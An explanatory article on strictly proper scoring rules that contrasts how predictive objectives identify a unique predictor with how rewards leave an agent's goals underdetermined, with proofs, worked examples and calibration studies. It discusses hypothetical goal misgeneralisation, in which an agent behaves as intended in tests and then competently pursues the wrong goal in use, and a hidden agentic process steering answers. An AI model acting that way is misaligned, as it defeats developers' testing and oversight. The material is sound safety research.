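# Strictly proper scoring rules identify predictors but not agents' goals

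## Training objectives, predictors and goals

A training objective is the numerical score that developers use to shape a machine-learning system. A neural network starts with more or less arbitrary parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training then changes those parameters in small steps that improve the score. Under a predictive objective, the system is a predictor. It outputs a probability for each possible outcome in a given context, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Under a reward objective, the system acts, and its score depends on what happens afterwards. Training on a reward objective can produce an agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected consequences.

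Most chatbots are trained both to predict how a cut-off text continues and to give answers that human raters like. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, named these as the two main driving forces of learning in general-purpose AI. Some AI safety researchers consider it important that a predictor's objective determines what a perfect predictor would answer, while the reward that trains an agent does not determine the agent's goal, meaning the utility or reward function that its choices serve.

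### Loss and prediction

A loss function assigns a number to a system's output, and lower numbers are better. Predictors are usually scored with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. If it rains, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it stays dry, which the forecaster gave a 20% chance, the loss is about 1.61. Confident mistakes produce large losses. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to the outcome that occurred would have a loss of about 4.61.

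Log loss is a scoring rule, a function that grades a reported probability distribution by the outcome that occurs. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Log loss is strictly proper. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no incentive to report the true probabilities.

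Language models first learn by next-token prediction. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. Given the sentence "The kettle is boiling", the model predicts what follows "The", then what follows "The kettle", and so on. If it gives "boiling" a probability of 0.3 after "The kettle is", its loss on that prediction is 1.20. The text contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything. The model's prediction also doesn't affect what it has to predict next. Even if it had given "broken" a high probability, the text would still continue with "boiling".

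### Reward and action

A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or transitions between states. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so as to raise the total reward that the policy can expect to collect. In symbols, it tries to maximise

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take a maze in which reaching the exit pays 1 and everything else pays 0. With γ at 0.9, an exit five steps away is worth 0.59 and an exit ten steps away is worth 0.35, so training favours short routes. A step along a corridor earns nothing by itself. Its whole value lies in where it leads.

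The two objectives differ in whether they grade an output directly, against an answer that the output cannot change, or through its effects. This difference does not depend on the choice of algorithm. The pseudonymous writer porby pointed out in *instrumentality makes agents agenty* that one could train a predictor by reinforcement learning, with a reward whose updates approximate those of the ordinary predictive loss. This would be inefficient, but in the limit it should produce an equivalent system.

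Reward is also easy to confuse with the goal of the system it trains. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, points out that in the standard set-up the policy chooses each action without using the reward, which only adjusts the policy between actions. If the policy pursues anything, that goal must therefore be represented in the policy itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related point that a utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward changes the network that receives it. For example, rewarding a robot for binning rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to the bin, and these may or may not amount to a desire for reward or for a tidy room.

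### What an objective can identify

An objective identifies something if, given unlimited data, only one such thing is optimal or fits the data. For example, the equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, but adding x − y = 2 does, since x must then be 6. Assuming unlimited data rules out ordinary statistical error, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the objective itself. Even when there is a unique best solution, finding it may take more training than is practical.

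Unlimited data are still data from somewhere. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* observes that "optimal performance" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a distribution of data as well as a loss function. The coverage of a training set-up is the set of contexts or states that its data reach with positive probability. For a predictor q under log loss, the expected loss is

L(q) = Σₓ d(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) · (−log q(y|x)),

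where d(x) is the probability that training presents context x, and p(y|x) is the true probability of outcome y in that context. If d(x) is zero, the whole term for x disappears. The predictor could give any answer there (short of breaking the arithmetic with an infinite loss) and its score would be the same.

So one can ask separately whether a training objective identifies an agent's behaviour on the covered cases, its behaviour elsewhere, and the internal goal, if there is one, that produces the behaviour. *Utility ≠ Reward* illustrates the difference with an example. Developers train an agent on mazes in which the exit door is always red, and reward it for reaching the exit. Then they freeze the policy and put it in new mazes, where the exits are blue and there are red objects as distractions. The agent might go to the blue exit, break down and walk into walls, or competently and consistently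 go to the red objects.

All three agents could have behaved identically and earned full reward on the mazes covered by training. They behave differently in the new mazes, and the natural explanation for two of them is that they have different goals, one seeking doors and the other seeking red things. The agent that walks into walls may not have a goal in any meaningful sense. *Utility ≠ Reward* compares such cases to bottle caps, which people have heavily optimised for a purpose but which don't pursue any goal themselves.

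Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not uniquely determine its utility function. An agent that assigns utility 2 to reaching a door makes the same choices in every possible maze as one that assigns utility 1. This ambiguity is harmless because it never affects a choice. The ambiguity between valuing doors and valuing red things matters, because the two goals lead to different choices once the exits are no longer red.

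### The thesis and where it comes from

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true probabilities get the best expected score, so predictive training with unlimited data has one best solution on every context that the data cover. Reward maximisation does not identify an agent's goals in this way. However much training data there is, many different utility functions can recommend the same behaviour on it, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Developers can therefore say what predictor perfect training would produce, but not what goals it would give an agent. Some researchers infer from this that advanced AI should be trained to predict and not to pursue goals.

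As stated, the thesis compares a predictor's *outputs* on covered cases with an agent's *goal*, which are different kinds of thing. Reward can also identify an agent's behaviour on covered cases, wherever one action is strictly better than the rest. And log loss does not identify a predictor's internal workings, since two networks can output the same probabilities by quite different computations. The comparison can be defended by pointing to what people want from each system. They want probabilities from a predictor, and the objective scores exactly those, but they want an agent to keep serving their purposes in situations where nobody graded it, which requires the right goal. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because people also ask predictors questions that no training data covered.

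No single author seems to have put forward the whole thesis. The pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential version of the predictive half in a 2022 essay on language models as simulators. Janus described the aim of predictive training as the "simulation objective", which is to model the distribution of the training data accurately. The strict version of this objective applies only to models trained with a proper scoring rule to minimise their error on a single step of prediction. As a model improves by this standard, it comes closer to the rule that generated the data, and text sampled from it token by token becomes harder to tell from the original.

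The strict version excludes generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples, such as pictures, that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. janus mentions one, trained on anime drawings, that always posed its characters with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator is judged only on the pictures it produces, so it can do well by leaving hands out, without learning the full distribution of drawings. A language model trained with log loss cannot avoid hard cases this way, because it has to put some probability on whatever word comes next in the training text and is scored on that probability.

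janus contrasted this with reward maximisation. When a reward evaluates whole trajectories, earlier actions can vary to serve later results, which is why it becomes useful to gather resources or avoid interruption. Single-step predictive accuracy scores each output by itself. Next-token training doesn't reward a model for steering conversations towards predictable text, as a system that "wants" to predict text might be expected to do, because the model's output never influences what it must predict next during training. The argument concerns what training rewards, and janus acknowledged that many different rules might fit the training distribution equally well and diverge outside it.

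A later reviewer of the essay objected that low loss does not show that a model works by simulating anything. Suppose a document gives a hash, the output of a one-way function, and then the input that produced it. The author had the input first, but a model predicting the document from left to right would have to work it out from the hash. The objection challenges an account of how predictors work inside but does not affect the claim about their best answers.

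In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", whose training objective would have a single optimal solution. They wanted this uniqueness for safety. If several answers to a question were equally correct, they argued, a hidden agentic process could choose among them to influence events without lowering its score. They found one such case in probability theory. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. They propose excluding contradictory questions.

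The sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), states the requirement formally. The objective J must equal zero for one predictor, Pₙ, and exceed zero for every other. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset of n observations, rather than the true distribution. For example, someone who starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely and then sees three heads in three tosses should assign a probability of 4/5 to heads on the next toss, even if the coin is fair. The target is therefore unique even with limited data, but it can be wrong, and reaching it may take unlimited computation.

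Besides uniqueness, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that such a system can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change does not help it meet its training objective.

The claim about agents' goals comes from other sources. *Utility ≠ Reward* argues that many distinct objectives produce the same behaviour in training and can lead to different behaviour afterwards. In early 2023, porby connected this to the claim about predictors in *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, which treats predictive loss as an extreme kind of reward that grades every output at once. Trillions of separately graded predictions leave much less room for undesirable goals than a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task. On this view, predictors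 and agents differ in degree, and porby granted that even dense grading constrains behaviour less outside the training distribution.

### Why the goal matters

A system's goal matters because developers cannot train it on every situation it will meet, and a capable agent's behavior in an unusual situation depends on its goal. *Utility ≠ Reward* concedes that if they could, the goal would hardly matter and they could judge the system by its performance alone. It replies that developers can at best know a system to be optimal on the training distribution.

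The maze example shows why this failure worries people more than incompetence does. An agent that walks into walls gets nothing done, and its developers will notice. An agent that heads for red objects keeps all its skill at navigating mazes but uses it to pursue the wrong thing. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than what its training reward measured. Greater capability makes the failure worse. Safety testing may also miss it, as Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025, because the agent can behave as intended throughout the tests and diverge only once it is in use.

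*Utility ≠ Reward* also gives an example from biology. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and humans have many aims associated with having descendants, such as starting a family. But few people care about replication itself. If they did, donating sperm and eggs would be far more common. Among our ancestors, pursuing these associated aims mostly led to the same behaviour as pursuing replication would have, and the behaviours diverged only when circumstances changed.

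A predictor can also go wrong in a context that its training never covered. porby expected a system with little training in pursuing distant goals to produce mostly nonsense there, in the form of badly calibrated probabilities that serve no goal, whereas an agent might competently pursue the wrong goal. porby had very little evidence for this conjecture when writing the essay, and asked other people to run the experiments.

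## Why a strictly proper scoring rule has one best answer

A good scoring rule has to make reporting the true probabilities the best strategy, even though the rule cannot use those probabilities, since nobody knows them. In 1950, the meteorologist Brier proposed a quadratic rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the general requirement was first stated clearly by John McCarthy in 1956. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports the probabilities he believes.

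### The definition

Let S(q, y) be the loss for reporting the distribution q when the outcome turns out to be y. If outcomes follow a true distribution p, the expected loss is

S(q; p) = Σᵧ p(y) S(q, y).

A scoring rule is proper if S(p; p) ≤ S(q; p) for every p and every q. It is strictly proper if, in addition, the two sides are equal only when q = p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition with the inequality reversed, because scores there are rewards to maximise.

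The condition has to hold for every p because whoever chooses the rule doesn't know p. A rule that gave its lowest loss to a report of 70%, whatever the outcome, would have a unique best report, but that report would carry no information about p.

The definition also considers only the expected loss. Chambers, Healy and Lambert note in *Dual Scoring* that economists using these rules traditionally assume forecasters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payment. A person who dislikes risk may prefer to misreport. Training doesn't have this problem, because it minimises the average loss itself.

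### Proofs for log loss and the Brier score

Under log loss, S(q, y) = −ln q(y). Adding and subtracting ln p(y) splits the expected loss into two parts:

−Σᵧ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σᵧ p(y) ln p(y) + Σᵧ p(y) ln( p(y)/q(y) ).

The sum −Σ p ln p is the entropy of p, written H(p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, written D(p‖q). Only the divergence depends on the report, so the best report minimises it.

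To show that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only at q = p, we can use the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1. This holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the outcomes that can occur gives

−D(p‖q) = Σᵧ p(y) ln( q(y)/p(y) ) ≤ Σᵧ p(y) ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 ) = Σᵧ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities in q add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if every ratio q(y)/p(y) equals 1, in which case q matches p on every outcome that can occur and has no probability left for the others. A report that gives zero probability to a possible outcome has an infinite expected loss, so it is never the best.

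Even a perfect predictor therefore has an expected loss of H(p). For a fair coin this is 0.693 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), and training cannot reduce it.

The Brier score adds up squared errors. Let yⱼ be 1 if outcome j occurs and 0 if it does not. The loss is Σⱼ (qⱼ − yⱼ)². Since yⱼ has mean pⱼ and variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), the expected loss is

Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)² + Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

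The report q affects the expected Brier score only through the sum of (qⱼ − pⱼ)², which is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. So the Brier score is strictly proper too. For a yes-or-no event, the two outcomes contribute equal amounts, and people often count only one of them. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* calls this the "half Brier" score. Its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

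### A 70% chance of rain

Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7. The table gives the expected result of several reports under four rules. The first three are losses. The fourth is a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher numbers are better.

| Reported chance of rain | Log loss | Half Brier loss | Chance that the likelier guess is wrong | Payment equal to the probability reported |
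|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

If it rains on seven days out of ten, log loss and the Brier score both favour a daily forecast of 0.7. Under log loss, exaggerating to 0.9 reduces the loss by about 0.25 nats on each wet day, or 1.76 in total, but increases it by about 1.10 on each dry day, or 3.30 in total.

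Strict propriety determines only which report is best, so the Brier score and log loss can rank wrong forecasts differently. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, but 0.9 is clearly worse under log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecast is scored only on whether the outcome it rated more likely occurs, with half credit for a report of 0.5, then every report above 0.5 is wrong 30% of the time. Reporting 0.7 does as well as any other report, so the rule is proper, but 0.51 and 0.99 do equally well, so it is not strictly proper. Training a system purely for accuracy still trains it to predict, but the objective determines only which side of 0.5 its probability should fall on. A prediction task therefore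 has a unique best answer only if the scoring rule provides one.

A rule that pays forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q, the expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The forecaster therefore expects to earn more by claiming to be certain of rain than by reporting 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery describe this rule, the linear score, as intuitively appealing but improper.

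A rule can also identify only one feature of a distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel give the example of scoring a forecast by the squared distance between its mean and the outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees. A forecaster who reports this distribution gets the same score as one who is certain of 15, a temperature that will not occur, because both forecasts have a mean of 15.

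### Proper rules and convex functions

Log loss and the Brier score belong to an infinite family of strictly proper scoring rules, all produced by one construction. For a yes-or-no event, we reverse the sign of the loss so that higher scores are better. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For the half Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both curves are lowest at p = 0.5, where the event is hardest to predict, and rise to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

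The expected score of a fixed report q is p times its score if the event happens, plus (1 − p) times its score if it doesn't, where p is the true probability. This is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the line never rises above G. It meets G at p = q, where the report is honest, so it is a tangent to G. A curve that never falls below its tangents is convex, so every proper rule gives a convex G.

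The argument also works in reverse. Start with any smooth convex function G, draw its tangent at q, and use the height of this line at p = 1 and p = 0 as the two scores:

score if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

score if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q).

The expected score of reporting q is then G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. Because G is convex, that height can't exceed G(p), so the rule is proper. If G is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point. Any report other than p then has a lower expected score, so the rule is strictly proper. If G has a straight stretch, all the reports inside it share a tangent and get the same scores.

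This method recovers the numbers for rain. The half Brier curve is at −0.21 when the probability is 0.7. Its tangent at 0.9 touches the curve at −0.09 and has a slope of 0.8, so at 0.7 the tangent is at −0.25. The two values at 0.7, −0.21 and −0.25, are the expected losses in the table with their signs reversed, and the gap of 0.04 is the extra expected loss from the false report.

Scoring only the likelier guess gives G(p) = max(p, 1 − p), the expected proportion of correct guesses. Its graph is a V with its corner at 0.5, and every report above 0.5 lies on the same straight line. (The best expected payoff from choosing among a finite number of actions is also made of straight pieces.)

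The linear payment fails because its lines are not tangents. An honest forecaster expects to earn p² + (1 − p)², which is convex, but the line belonging to a report crosses this curve instead of touching it. Using the curve's actual tangents changes the payment to

2q(y) − Σⱼ qⱼ²,

which is the Brier score apart from a constant. The subtracted sum grows as the report becomes more confident, and this removes the incentive to exaggerate. In the example, claiming to be certain of rain now earns 0.4 on average, while honesty earns 0.58.

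McCarthy stated the general theorem in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's version. Gneiting and Raftery proved a form that covers general probability spaces, provided that honest reports have finite expected scores and no report has an infinitely good expected score. The reasoning is the same with more than two outcomes, except that planes replace the tangent lines. Any bounded, strictly convex function generates a strictly proper rule, so rules with a unique best report are common.

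The curvature of G determines how strongly a rule discourages different errors. For smooth rules on yes-or-no events, Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, show that the expected loss changes with the report q at a rate of (q − p)w(q), where p is the true probability and w is the second derivative of G. Wherever w is positive, moving q towards p lowers the expected loss, so the loss has no local minimum there except at q = p. The half Brier score has w = 2 everywhere. Log loss has w = 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a report of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so it is far more sensitive to errors near certainty.

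### What is special about log loss

Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only local rule that is strictly proper, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

McCutcheon gives a short proof, following a 1966 result by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Suppose the loss is f(q(y)) for some differentiable function f. Take an honest report and move a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected loss changes by about

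ε( p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂) ).

If honesty is the best report, this must be zero, because otherwise moving probability in one direction or the other would lower the loss. So p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). With a third outcome to take the remaining probability, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Therefore x f′(x) is constant for x between 0 and 1, which means f(x) is a multiple of ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon also shows that the result holds without assuming that f is differentiable, as long as it is strictly decreasing.

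The argument fails with two outcomes because p₂ must equal 1 − p₁. The equation then relates only p and 1 − p, so many other rules satisfy it. The half Brier score is local in this case because the probability of rain determines the probability of no rain.

Whether locality is desirable depends on the purpose. McCutcheon argues for it with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives probabilities of 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and any other number. Beatrice gives the same outcomes 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Under the full Brier score, Amy's loss is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Log loss gives both of them 0.357.

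Weather forecasters often want a score that rewards near misses, which log loss does not do. If the temperature turns out to be 19 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 20 seems better than one concentrated on 35. Many meteorologists therefore use other strictly proper rules that take distance into account.

Log loss is also unbounded. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that it treats giving zero probability to a very improbable event as an "unforgivable sin" if the event occurs. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster can easily avoid an infinite loss, since even an outcome given one chance in a trillion gives a loss of only about 40 bits (28 nats) if it occurs. The expected penalty for misjudging a tiny probability can also be very small, despite the worry that log loss is too sensitive to such differences. If an event has a true probability of one in 100,000 and the forecaster says one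 in 10 billion, the expected extra loss is only about 0.0001 nats. The true probability is still the unique best report, but only by that small margin.

### From single tokens to whole texts

A predictor answers questions in many contexts. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that covers this case. Under a strictly proper rule, the average loss over all contexts is lowest only if the predictor reports the true conditional distribution in each context, except perhaps on a set of contexts with probability zero. When there are finitely many outcomes, this holds because a predictor that can answer each context separately can minimise every context's term in the average at once.

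A language model's answers in separate contexts combine into a distribution over whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it:

q(x₁, …, x_T) = q(x₁) · q(x₂|x₁) · … · q(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

In the earlier example, "The kettle is boiling", the model might give "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "kettle" 0.001, "is" 0.2 and "boiling" 0.3 as before. The losses are 3.00, 6.91, 1.61 and 1.20, which add up to 12.72. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.000003, and minus its logarithm is also 12.72. The two match because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total log loss over tokens always equals the log loss on the whole text. The proof of strict propriety therefore applies to whole texts, and only the true distribution over texts minimises the expected total loss, even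 though the training program scores one token at a time.

Log loss is practical to compute on whole texts because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the text that occurred. The Brier score would require summing the squared probabilities of every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

Other strictly proper rules can still identify the same distribution if developers apply them token by token. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that under any such rule the true conditional probabilities are the unique best predictions at each step, and multiplying them gives the true probability of every text. With these other rules, however, the sum of the token scores doesn't exactly match a score for the whole text.

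The mismatch affects imperfect predictors. McCutcheon imagines two forecasters who both treat rain in New York and rain in Tokyo as independent. The first gives each city a probability of 1/2, and the second gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both cities. Adding the half Brier losses for the two cities gives 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.48 for the second, so the second does better. Applying the full Brier score to the four possible combinations of weather gives 0.75 and 0.84, so the first does better. With log loss, the totals are 1.39 and 1.32 by either method, so the second does better both ways.

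Shao and colleagues also trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with three strictly proper rules: log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the probability vector. All three have the same best answer, but log loss improved the models fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, while the Brier score came last. They suggest that log loss may have an advantage early in training because its gradients are larger then. But switching to the Brier or spherical score for later fine-tuning could improve the models' text.

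## What the single optimum guarantees about a trained predictor

The theorem about strictly proper scoring rules describes an ideal predictor that can give any answer in any context and whose expected loss can be calculated exactly. A trained network's parameters come from repeatedly lowering the loss on a finite sample of text. The network will match the true distribution only if four further conditions hold.

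### Conditions for reaching the optimum

The network must be able to express the true distribution. Suppose a crude model cannot tell two equally common kinds of day apart, and the true probability of rain is 0.9 on one kind and 0.1 on the other. Its best answer is 0.5, which is wrong for both. If the wetter kind is three times as common, the best answer rises to 0.7. The objective still has a best solution, but it is a compromise that depends on how often each context occurs. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore require at least one correct causal model among the hypotheses their system can consider. They defend this requirement by noting that the hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. A network of limited size may still be unable to use a theory that can be written in these forms.

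The guarantee also requires unlimited data. On a finite sample, the lowest log loss comes from reporting the observed frequencies. After three heads in three tosses, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives heads a probability of 1, even if the coin is fair. The problem is serious for language because most long passages occur only once in the training text, and a model minimises its training loss on them by memorising the one continuation of each. Developers don't want such a model, so they test on text held back from training and rely on the network's structure to carry patterns from one context to another, though strict propriety doesn't explain why this works.

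Training must also reach the optimum. Training adjusts parameters, which affect many probabilities at once, and small steps that lower the loss may stop somewhere other than its minimum. This would not happen if training could adjust each reported probability directly, because moving it towards the truth would always lower the log loss. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared a related problem, finding all the plausible theories that explain some data, to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The explorer may chart several peaks accurately and never learn that another exists. They suggest giving the system every theory that humans have proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss the known ones.

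Finally, the context must have a positive probability of appearing in training. A genuine newspaper from 2040 cannot appear in text that developers collected in 2026, so training on any amount of that text would not directly score a model's predictions of how the newspaper's articles continue.

No real network meets all four conditions exactly. How close trained networks come is a question for measurement.

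### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

A predictor at the optimum is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Researchers can check this without knowing the true distribution. But calibration is weaker than being right about each case. In a city where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says 70% every day is calibrated and has an average log loss of 0.611. A forecaster who could tell the wet days from the dry ones in advance would have a loss of zero.

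The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why a network can be calibrated even when it is far from the global optimum. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its log loss on those questions by about 0.023 nats. If this correction is easy to learn, training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction from a particular family would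 reduce its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that predictive training finds the corrections that are easy to learn.

To test the idea, Nakkiran and colleagues asked models the same question many times and used another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They measured a model's confidence as the share of replies giving the most common answer. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only predictive training, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but were not reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step first. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles. In their account, a model can correct its confidence only if it can estimate, before it starts writing,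 which answer it will reach, and this is difficult when the reasoning is long.

Later training was already known to harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the findings that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen their calibration, even when accuracy improves.

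The mathematics of scoring rules suggests one reason. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the model chooses its answer by sampling from a distribution q. If answer y is correct with probability p(y), the expected reward is

Σᵧ p(y) q(y).

The expected reward equals the expected payment under the linear score, the improper rule that rewards exaggeration. Training on this reward therefore pushes the sampling probabilities towards certainty, so they no longer measure how likely the answer is to be correct.

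Human feedback adds a further bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes evidence that reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Many benchmarks also give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

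Recent measurements mostly agree that the damage to calibration is real but reversible. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on human preferences had calibration errors of 14% to 20%, and further fine-tuning reduced these to between 2% and 7%. Fine-tuning even further to improve performance eventually meant trading away some calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3 models, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning them on correct answers with log loss gave an average calibration error of 0.034, while more reinforcement learning gave 0.135. The reinforcement learning result was slightly better than the starting point, but only because the models' accuracy had risen towards their confidence.

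Reinforcement learning does not have to harm calibration, because the effect depends on what the reward measures. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) built the reward from a model's own confidence, and calibration improved without reducing accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests.

Base models aren't calibrated on everything, either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it evaluated on mathematical reasoning, mostly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues would predict the base models' poor calibration if the models reasoned at length before answering. The poor calibration also shows that a predictive objective doesn't by itself produce trustworthy confidence on hard problems.

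### Rare contexts

Calibration is an average over many answers, and so is the loss. Suppose the next token in some context is certain, but a model gives it a probability of only 0.001. The loss there is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats. If this context makes up one in a million of those the model sees, the mistake raises its average loss by only

6.9 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000007 nats.

A random test set of a million contexts has a 37% chance of missing a context that occurs once in a million. But if contexts occur at the same rate in use, that context will come up about a thousand times in a billion predictions.

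A low average loss limits how common bad errors can be. A predictor's excess loss, meaning its average loss minus the minimum possible, equals the average over contexts of the divergence D(p‖q) between the true distribution p and the predicted distribution q. If this average is ε, the share of contexts with a divergence of at least δ cannot exceed ε/δ, because those contexts alone would otherwise push the average above ε. With an excess of 0.01 nats, mistakes as bad as giving a probability of 0.001 to a token that is certain to come next can affect at most about one context in 700. Milder mistakes can be far more common. An error of 0.1 in the probability of some event requires a divergence of only about 0.02 nats, so nearly half of all contexts could contain one.

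Developers cannot observe this excess directly either. They see the total loss, which also includes the entropy of the text, and nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human writing is. A model's loss may have stopped falling because the model is close to the optimum or because training has stalled.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address overconfidence by defining a property called epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, a predictor fails on a question if it gives an answer a probability above 95% when the ideal probability is below 90%, or below 5% when the ideal is above 10%. They prove that the share of questions with such failures tends to zero as training continues. This follows directly from their earlier assumption that errors of any fixed size become vanishingly rare, because every failure is an error of more than 0.05.

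Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it in new conditions. The guarantee also concerns questions drawn from the usual distribution. A person who deliberately searches for a failure draws from a different distribution, and Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their argument.

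### What the optimum leaves open

Many different sets of parameters could give a predictor the exact true probabilities on every covered context. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the outputs, so it is harmless. It matters more when networks produce the same outputs through different computations. One network might answer multiplication problems by recalling the products and another by multiplying. Both would give the same answers to problems in the training data, but the first would fail on larger numbers.

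In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on the training distribution, and they show how often this happens in practice. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference.

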